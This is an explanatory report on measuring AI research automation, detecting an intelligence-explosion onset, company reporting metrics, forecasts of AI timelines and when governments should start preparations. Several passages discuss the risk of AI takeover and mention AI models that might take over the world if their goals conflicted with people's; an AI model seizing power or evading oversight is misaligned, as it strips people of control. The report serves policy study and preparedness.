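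A share like this can rise very quickly without a similar rise in progress. DeepMind's AI wrote most of its production code while its capability index stayed on its old trend, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. AI may first take over tasks that weren't holding up the research.

The amount of code has the same weakness as a measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. The result depends on how well code can substitute for the other work that research needs. If the two matter equally and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, so that output is the square root of their product,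 eight times as much code makes research about 2.8 times as productive. If every result instead needs a fixed amount of each, more code adds nothing once researchers run short of good ideas to test.

Surveying researchers doesn't solve the measurement problem. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal, but METR considers this very weak evidence. In May 2026 METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. People may also report gains in speed rather than gains in value. METR (2026) distinguishes the two because someone with an AI assistant may finish many extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

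Controlled studies can underestimate how much AI speeds up work. When METR (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on software developers' speed by having them do some tasks without it, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

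Combined company revenue, another possible measure of AI progress, can accelerate even when no company's growth rate rises. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

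### Which curves still fit

A single steady trend since 2023 fits the measurements badly, at least in mathematics and programming. The steady curve in the 64-fold example therefore poorly describes recent AI progress as a whole, although it may describe the period since September 2024 quite well. Long plateaus with very large jumps fit that period badly, since public models kept setting records every few months. A milder version of the plateau-and-jump pattern, with a flat 2023 followed by a modest step and a steeper slope, fits as well as anything else.

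These data cannot rule out a threshold that AI has not yet reached, because people who expect one would also have predicted two years of ordinary progress.

It is also too early to tell whether progress is fast but steady or still accelerating. Epoch's straight-line projection for reasoning models reaches about 170 points at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166 to 176. If the best public models had been on that line on 1 September and had then begun to improve twice as fast, they would reach about 175 by the end of December, which is still within the interval Epoch projects without any acceleration.

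## Whether the onset can be recognised in time to respond

By the time an observer can tell accelerating progress from steady progress, there is less time left to respond. Using a simplified model of automated AI research, Li and colleagues calculated that the observer would have between just over a week and ten months left, depending on the step size.

### Advances that arrive at random

The model keeps the feedback equation of Chan and colleagues but replaces its smooth growth with separate advances, each of which multiplies software quality by the same step size. The wait for each advance is random, and the chance that it arrives tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. Better software makes the next advance likely to come sooner. The calculations below use Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β.

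Suppose every advance doubles software quality. The average waits between advances then match the shrinking doubling times that Chan and colleagues calculated, which start at 4.5 months and add up to 19 months. Actual waits will vary, and the first has a 20 percent chance of lasting less than a month and a 5 percent chance of lasting more than 13.5 months. The original equation's single explosion date therefore becomes a range of possible dates. Chance affects only the timing, because every history in the model explodes if r is above 1, and none does otherwise.

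The explosion date, by which infinitely many advances would have arrived, corresponds to the vertical asymptote of the original equation. No real process reaches it, but it marks the end of the period the equation can describe. The table gives the date, in months from the start, for four step sizes.

| Step size | Average first wait | Mean date | 5–95 percent range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
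| 1 percent | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10 percent | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

With 1 percent steps, the date depends on hundreds of short waits, and the unusually long and short ones mostly cancel out. With tenfold steps, the first wait alone makes up more than half of the average total, so very early and very late dates are both more likely. Someone who expects punctuated progress has reason to plan for a longer wait on average, but also for a takeoff that is over within a year.

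Part of the rise in the mean dates occurs because Li and colleagues gave all four cases the same initial growth rate, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. With 1 percent steps, growth speeds up during the first doubling, so that doubling takes just under 4 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the mean date would be about 19 months, the same as with doubling steps. The relative width of the ranges doesn't depend on how the cases are matched.

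The ranges are probably too narrow for any given average step. Real advances differ in size, and equal steps produce the most predictable timing for a given mean date. The model also assumes that the length of a stall so far doesn't help predict how much longer it will last, but Yin and Wang found in nine fields that stalls tend to persist.

### Why the forecast stays vague

Forecasts of the date become more precise in calendar time as it approaches, but not relative to the time remaining. After six doublings, 3.8 months remain on average, with a 5–95 percent range of 1.9 to 6.3 months. The top of that range is still 3.3 times the bottom, as it was at the start. Li and colleagues proved that the remaining time, as a multiple of the current average wait for an advance, has the same distribution whatever has happened so far. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter would have to move the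 expected date earlier after each advance and later on each day without one. Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

Progress in processes of this kind can also speed up and slow down in ever shorter cycles. A monitor could use these cycles to estimate the date of takeoff only if they were large enough to detect. If each advance doubles the rate at which later ones arrive, the cycles change the average pace by only a few parts in a quadrillion. The change reaches 11 percent only if each advance makes later ones arrive ten times as often.

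### How long the observer must wait

Li and colleagues then asked how soon an observer could distinguish an acceleration from steady progress, in which advances keep arriving at the same average rate. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer sees every advance, knows the initial rate, and knows how much each advance would raise the rate if progress were accelerating. The observer decides once, after a set number of advances. That number must be large enough to keep the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real acceleration each at or below 5 percent.

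| Step size | Advances needed | Months until the decision | Months left (mean) | Months left (5–95 percent range) | Growth in software quality by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 | 3.6-fold |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 | 17-fold |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.85–2.8 | 512-fold |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 | 100,000-fold |

With 1 percent steps, the observer can decide while 60 percent of the expected time remains. With doubling steps, by the time the observer can decide, advances are arriving 11 times as often as at the start and less than two months remain.

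Small steps help because they give the observer many more waits to compare. The early waits are almost useless because, with 1 percent steps, the second wait is on average only 0.4 percent shorter than the first, and a single wait can easily be half or twice its average. Later waits provide most of the evidence, since the hundredth is on average 32 percent shorter than the first.

Let ℓ be the amount by which each advance raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate, about 0.0039 for 1 percent steps. After k advances, the logarithm has risen by kℓ, and the next wait provides evidence in proportion to (kℓ)². Over n waits, this adds up to roughly ℓ²n³/3. For 5 percent errors the total has to reach about 11, which gives

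n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

when steps are small. Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. If steps shrink to an eighth of their size, the observer needs four times as many of them. But since each one raises the pace only an eighth as much, the pace has gone through only half as many doublings by the time of the decision.

An observer who accepts a higher chance of error can decide sooner. By the same formula, allowing a 20 percent chance of each error cuts the number of 1 percent steps from 130 to about 83 and leaves about 12 months instead of 10. A government could reasonably accept those odds for a cheap response but not for an expensive one.

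The test also checks only whether tenfold advances are arriving faster and faster, which is a narrower question than a government might ask. It takes five advances to show that with this much confidence. But everyone would notice a tenfold advance when it arrived, so a government willing to act on the size of the first one would not have to wait for the other four.

### When a twelve-month response has to start

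With doubling steps, there is a 95 percent chance that the remaining time is at least 2.148 times the current expected doubling time. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready, a response must therefore start while

expected doubling time ≥ lead time / 2.148

For a 12-month response, this gives a minimum doubling time of 5.59 months. Li and colleagues assume a doubling time of 4.5 months today, so if AI took over all the research now, a response that started the same day would be too late by this standard. It would still have an 86 percent chance of being ready in time. To reach 95 percent, it would have to start at least 2.3 months before full automation, and a measure that takes three years would have to start about 26 months before.

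A planner who relied on the average remaining time would wait much too long. That average is 4.22 doubling times, so a 12-month response would seem to fit until the doubling time fell to 2.8 months. A response started then would be late more often than not.

Smaller steps leave more time to respond. The same reasoning applied to the other step sizes' ranges gives a minimum doubling time of about 3.5 months for 1 percent steps, 4.0 months for 10 percent steps and 7.8 months for tenfold steps. If progress is smooth enough, a 12-month response can therefore wait until the pace has risen by about a quarter, but it can't wait for the test, which leaves only 9.4 months at the same level of confidence. With doubling steps, a response that starts after the test has to work within about 26 days.

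The warning time is also shorter than the remaining time in the table, because a response usually has to be in place well before the explosion date. A safeguard against AI-designed viruses, for example, is no use if it arrives after the systems that can design them.

The rule depends on the expected doubling time, which nobody can observe directly when steps are large. If the true average is 4.5 months, there is a 29 percent chance that a particular doubling takes longer than 5.59 months. An official who saw only one such doubling would wrongly conclude there was still time to wait.

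### Assumptions that help or hurt the observer

Most of the simplifications in the test make detection look easier than it would be. Calculations by Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.59 times as many advances. With 1 percent steps, that means about 207 advances instead of 130, which leaves about 7.5 months instead of 10. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of advances is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as steady progress. The observer must first choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

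The observer in the test also knows that any acceleration began with the first advance on record. A real monitor has years of earlier data and doesn't know where to start counting. The earlier data would help establish the normal pace, but if the onset came last month, only last month's advances contain any evidence of it. A real monitor would also check repeatedly instead of once, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Li and colleagues leave both problems open.

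It is also unclear what counts as one advance. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results. Either number could reasonably serve as the count of advances. So could the number of results that later work relies on, but that would take much longer to find out.

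Other assumptions understate how much time an observer would have. The model begins with AI already doing all the research, so it leaves out the period when people still do part of it. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation. A monitor who noticed that earlier speed-up would gain time. Training runs and other delays would also lengthen the last doublings, which take only days or weeks in the model.

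The limits Li and colleagues derive apply to an observer who knows only when advances arrived. A real monitor could also ask a company how much of its research AI is doing and what is slowing the rest.

### What people outside the companies can see

At present, outsiders mostly see finished models. Suppose a company makes 1 percent improvements and releases a new model each time they add up to a doubling. Its staff see about 70 advances for every one the public sees. Outsiders are still better off than if each doubling were a single discovery, because the total of 70 short waits varies much less than one long wait. But they get less information than the staff, and get it later. With 1 percent steps, a three-month delay before each release would use up almost a third of the ten months that remain after the test.

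Companies publish some internal figures, but these are hard to relate to the quantities in the model. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that this measures running time, not effective research labour or r. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the increase coincided with more computing power as well as greater use of agents.

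The indicators can also conflict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The company warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October. Someone tracking benchmarks would therefore date the onset earlier than someone tracking real work.

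Some of the disagreement is about definitions. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Under the first definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise test for an intelligence explosion and leave developing one to future work.

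### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to file standard reports with officials and independent auditors. To detect the onset, they ask for the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. To judge whether an explosion is likely, they ask how much computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks are holding research back. They also ask how companies oversee their internal AI systems, where those systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

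*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and more detailed paper by some of the same researchers, proposes 14 metrics. The table shows five of them that bear on the onset.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation or acceleration | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls faster than before | May require extra training runs |
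| How researchers spend their time | Shifts towards checking AI's work | Tracking raises privacy concerns |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Headcount falls | Budgets also affect hiring |
| Use of computing power | More goes to running AI inside the company | Someone has to classify each use |
| Computing share of research spending | Rises | Chip prices also affect it |

No single metric is enough, so the paper recommends reading them together. A fall in headcount alone could mean a company is short of money, but automation would be a much better explanation if computing power also shifted to internal AI systems and efficiency improved faster than before. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

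How often companies report matters as much as what they report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines the efficiency metric as a year-on-year change. With 1 percent steps, the observer in the test reaches a decision after 6.6 months, so a yearly figure could arrive after most of the warning time had passed. Monthly figures would be noisier but far more useful. Other metrics are inherently slow. For example, companies can count defects in AI-written code only after someone finds them, a weakness that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also points out.

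In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that companies have automated, the computing power they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. They conclude that it is unclear how much AI is speeding up its own development.

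OpenAI has since published some evidence on the last of these. For the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, Infobae reports. This may be an early sign of a very important change, but the evidence is a few people's recollections at one company.

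Such disclosures are voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy releases by companies, and notes that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on the automation of research. Chan and colleagues find the same gap in the rules of California, New York and the European Union. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require transparency about the risks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI also says governments should make companies track and publish indicators of self-improvement.

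The figures on likelihood could be more valuable than those on onset, because they could give a warning before any acceleration begins. To estimate r better, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, and only the companies have most of that data. Good evidence that r was well above 1, and that a lack of computing power would not hold research back, would justify starting the slowest preparations while people were still doing much of the work.

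## How to plan across a wide range of possible dates

Some preparations take longer than any warning is likely to last, so people have to decide when to start them without knowing when takeoff will begin. In the essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues that people should spread their expectations over a very wide range of dates and plan for the whole range, instead of taking the common shortcut of working back from the most likely date.

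### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord's dates are for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. He chose this point because it would disrupt any plan that had not yet produced its benefits. Acceleration would probably begin somewhat earlier, since the rate of progress has to rise before it can double. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

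Part of his reason is that well-informed people disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The median estimate of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was 2045 for AI that could do all remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that equally capable people with different evidence are very probably wrong.

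Individual forecasters also have wide ranges. At the time of Ord's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of early dates who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work. But he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ended after 2050. Divided by American presidential term, his forecast gave 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after and 24 percent to all later ones. By his estimates, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

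Some of the disagreement over dates comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Yet people with similar training who use the same definitions and data reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would only partly narrow the range.

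Ord warns policymakers against treating the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because he expects it to last until events are already under way, when only crude responses will be possible. The detection results of Li and colleagues support him, especially if progress comes in large steps.

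### Slow projects and the risk of being too late

Ord also thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that take years to have an effect. A book needs about five years to be written, published and widely read. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book loses about 20 percent of its expected value. If it would otherwise do twice as much good as a quick project, it would still do 1.6 times as much in expectation. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

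Some slow projects also grow after they start. About ten years before the essay, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had not then heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them.

The calculation depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who thinks transformative AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable as a quick project to be equally worth doing.

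The later transformative AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want. A plan that depends on the current heads of a few American companies would then be of little use, while one that no government would consider today might be popular. Ord therefore suggests being more open to ideas that can't work yet. He also advises against public claims that would discredit the speaker if transformative AI took another decade.

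### The forecasts of November 2026

Eight months after Ord's essay, several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already moved its dates somewhat earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

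The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

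These dates come from several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The main model gives a median of February 2027 among the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. A model that predicted the present so badly is a weak basis for a precise date, but the surprise is still a good reason to take early dates more seriously.

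Naam argues that real work inside companies shows much slower gains than such forecasts assume. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the case for a smooth takeoff, now thinks a very fast one may be close. In an interview published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He accepts that machine learning is messier than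 mathematics and more limited by computing power (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

Other forecasters changed their dates less or kept later ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Patel, who interviewed them, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of superintelligence coming.

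| Source of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 |

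The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, and the first two assume that nobody slows development, but they still leave a wide range of dates. Even Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will not beat top experts by the end of 2027. The November evidence is a reason to give early dates more probability, but a planner who now dropped all work that takes more than a year would be relying on one report about one company.

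### Why the average date is a poor guide

Suppose AI takes over all the research tomorrow. Even then, a planner who does not know the returns to research effort, r, cannot use the average wait for an explosion. In the smooth version of the feedback equation, the wait is

T = 1 / (g · β · (r − 1))

where g is the initial growth rate, about 0.154 per month for a 4.5-month doubling time, and β is 1.01. The wait depends on how far r is above 1.

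| r | Wait until the equation's explosion date |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |

Each time r gets ten times closer to 1, the wait becomes ten times longer, while the chance of r being that close falls by about a factor of ten. Each step therefore adds about the same amount to the average wait, and there are infinitely many steps. Li and colleagues proved that the average wait is infinite if r can take values on both sides of 1, with no gap separating those values from 1. The average is infinite even among only the cases where r is above 1, all of which end in an explosion.

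In the illustration with an uncertain r, the chance of waiting more than t months for an explosion approaches 8.67/t for long waits, so doubling the wait roughly halves the chance. The chance of waiting more than five years is 15 percent, and the chance of waiting more than ten is 7.4 percent. So if an explosion is certain to come eventually but five years pass without one, there is about an even chance of waiting at least five more.

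The infinite average shows that averages in general can mislead, but it is not a forecast, since nobody expects r to stay fixed for centuries. If a forecaster ignores waits beyond some cutoff, raising the cutoff from 10 to 100 years adds about 20 months to the average but doesn't change the chance of an explosion in the next year, which is about a third in the illustration.

In the illustration, five years of full automation without an explosion lower the chance that r is above 1 from 74 to about 30 percent. A government could then reasonably spend less on upkeep, but because of the long tail, it would be wrong to treat the danger as over.

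The most useful number for a decision is the chance that takeoff begins before a measure is ready. The average onset date doesn't give this chance, and the median gives it only for a measure that would be ready on the median date.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

If the onset could come in 2027 or 2045, a planner also has to decide how much effort to devote to each date. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a general version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Work on a problem has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on later risks before they arrive, so an hour spent on a risk that may come soon should usually do more good.

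Ord suspects that people who already specialise in AI safety have gone further and are betting on an early date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, questions whether early dates deserve the extra weight. It compares how much good the same effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

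More time lets people recruit, train and raise money. The effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two- to sixfold. But governments and other funders would probably also do more by then, leaving fewer good opportunities.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. The note estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 percent better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a fast, early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2035 case would also be 55 to 90 percent better than the 2045 case, in which the note forecasts more influence for authoritarian governments such as China's. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much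 good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover matters most if automation is 2 to 10 years away. Researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plan for automation early in that period. Funders should plan for it later in the period, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in a year. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, matter most if automation is more than 10 years away.

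The percentages are guesses about the value of whole futures, and a government has little reason to adopt them. The point about funders is much stronger, because it depends only on how long organisations take to grow. Supporters of early weighting can also reply that the note leaves out probability. Someone who puts a 50 percent chance on 2027 and a 10 percent chance on the years around 2035 should aim at 2035 only if the same effort would do at least five times as much good then. Differences of 30 to 50 percent are far too small to meet that threshold, although Ord thinks the best slow projects can have a fivefold advantage.

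Separating measures by lead time resolves much of this dispute. A measure that takes three years can't help if the onset comes in 2027, however unprepared the world is, so all its value comes from later dates. The case for hedging towards early dates therefore applies to measures that people can finish quickly. Some of these will also help if the onset comes later. Sarma and colleagues note that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones.

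### An illustrative decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A measure takes 3 years to build. It costs 1 to set up and 0.2 a year to run, from the day work begins until the onset. It cuts the loss from 50 to 10 if it is ready at the onset, and does nothing otherwise. The hazard rate is 5 percent, which is the chance that the onset comes in a given year if it has not come before. There is no warning, and later costs and losses count as much as earlier ones.

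Waiting a year saves the first year's running cost of 0.2. There is a 5 percent chance that the onset comes during that year, and then the setup cost of 1 is also saved, because it would be too late to set up the measure. The total expected saving is 0.25.

Waiting means the measure is ready after four years instead of three. This matters only if the onset comes in the fourth year, which has a chance of 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4.3 percent. The delay then adds 40 to the loss, so waiting raises the expected loss by about 1.7, almost seven times the saving. The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates.

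| Hazard rate per year | Expected saving from waiting a year | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The saving and the cost are equal at a hazard rate of just over 0.5 percent a year. They are equal again at about 68 percent, because at that rate the onset will almost certainly come before anyone can finish the measure. It is better to start now if the rate is between these two.

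Most of the published forecasts fall well inside this range. Ord's 1-in-5 chance over five years is about 4.4 percent a year. Erdil's 20 percent chance before 2029 is about 10 percent a year, and Kokotajlo's 50 percent chance before the same date is about 28 percent a year. Even the survey's median of 2116 for the full automation of labour corresponds to about 0.8 percent a year, if the hazard stays constant. These forecasts are for milestones other than the onset, but the range is wide enough that the difference hardly matters, so people whose dates differ by decades should agree about this measure.

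They agree because the measure is so effective. If it cut the loss by only 4 instead of 40, it would be worth starting only at hazard rates between about 11 and 22 percent. Erdil's rate would be slightly too low, because the running costs would probably build up for years before the onset, and Kokotajlo's would be too high, because the onset would probably come before the measure was in place. Better forecasts are most useful for measures that are expensive or weak.

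With a constant hazard rate, the comparison is also the same every year. An official who decides to wait this year will therefore have the same reason to wait every later year, and will never start preparing unless they learn something new.

### When waiting costs little

The example assumes no warning. If everyone instead recognises the onset at once and the loss comes at least three years later, the official can start on the day of the onset and still finish in time. Waiting then has no downside and saves 0.2 a year.

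A warning of one or two years does not reduce the expected loss from waiting. With one year of warning, a measure started today protects against any onset after the second year. Delaying it by a year leaves the third year unprotected, at an expected loss of 1.8. With two years of warning, the expected loss from the delay is 1.9. These figures are slightly higher than 1.7 because the unprotected year is closer, so the onset is less likely to have come before it. The warning does shorten the total time without protection, but the official still has to start before the onset.

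The official doesn't know how long the warning will be. If there will be either at least three years' warning or none, waiting another year makes sense only for someone about 88 percent sure of getting the three years. The remaining times that Li and colleagues calculated are far shorter than three years, at least for software. The cutoff would be less sharp if the loss built up gradually after the onset, because a late measure would still prevent part of it.

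Waiting can also be worthwhile if it brings information. Economists treat a decision to postpone an irreversible investment as a "real option", which is valuable because the investor may learn, before paying, that the investment is a mistake. Suppose a study due in a year will show whether the hazard rate is 10 percent or zero, and the two are equally likely. If it is zero, an official who has already started has wasted 1.2. Waiting therefore saves 0.75 on average, but it loses 1.46 because the hazard rate may turn out to be 10 percent. It is still better to start now and cancel later if the study shows a hazard rate of zero.

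If the measure cost 3 to set up, waiting would save 1.85, so the official should wait for the study. If no study were coming, the measure would be worth starting at once, even at this higher cost. Waiting makes sense only if the information will arrive soon and be clear enough to change the decision, so another year of ambiguous benchmark results would not justify the delay. The official can often split the measure, paying for the design and legal work now and leaving the expensive construction until the study is finished. This keeps most of the value of waiting and shortens the remaining lead time.

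Ord considered a similar problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People usually understand a danger better as it gets closer, so work done later is less likely to be misdirected. But some work is more valuable when done early, such as setting the direction of a new field, improving one's skills, or recruiting people who will do further work. An official who waits to learn more about the onset of takeoff should therefore keep paying for the training and research that a later response would need.

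## Which preparations are worth making before the onset

Several groups have listed measures that governments should start before the onset. Their critics accept some of the proposals but think acting on a forecast has its own drawbacks.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" that officials often face with AI. Acting on weak evidence may produce useless measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected when the danger arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) favour acting early, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half, and think one could quite possibly start in the next ten years. Much of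 the preparation, they argue, would waste little if the explosion never comes and be enormously valuable if it does.

The main worry in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is that institutions are slow. The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but they would not shorten terms of office or legal notice periods. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

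MacAskill and Moorhouse would start now on problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, and on those where a chance to act will disappear. They would leave some other problems for later. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help govern it.

One such chance is for the United States and China to agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. While neither knows who will lead, each may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them. A country that knows it is ahead no longer has that reason to sign.

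The insurance comparison is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show which measures are worth their price. No household insures against everything, and a hundred cheap measures add up to an expensive programme. The dilemma is also much milder for responses that work quickly enough to be started after the onset.

### Defences that AI cannot hurry

Work on some defences has to begin much earlier than on others. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both. Chan and colleagues contrast this with disease. AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person. Defence would fall further behind if AI models became able to help with biological weapons before developers had good safeguards against misuse.

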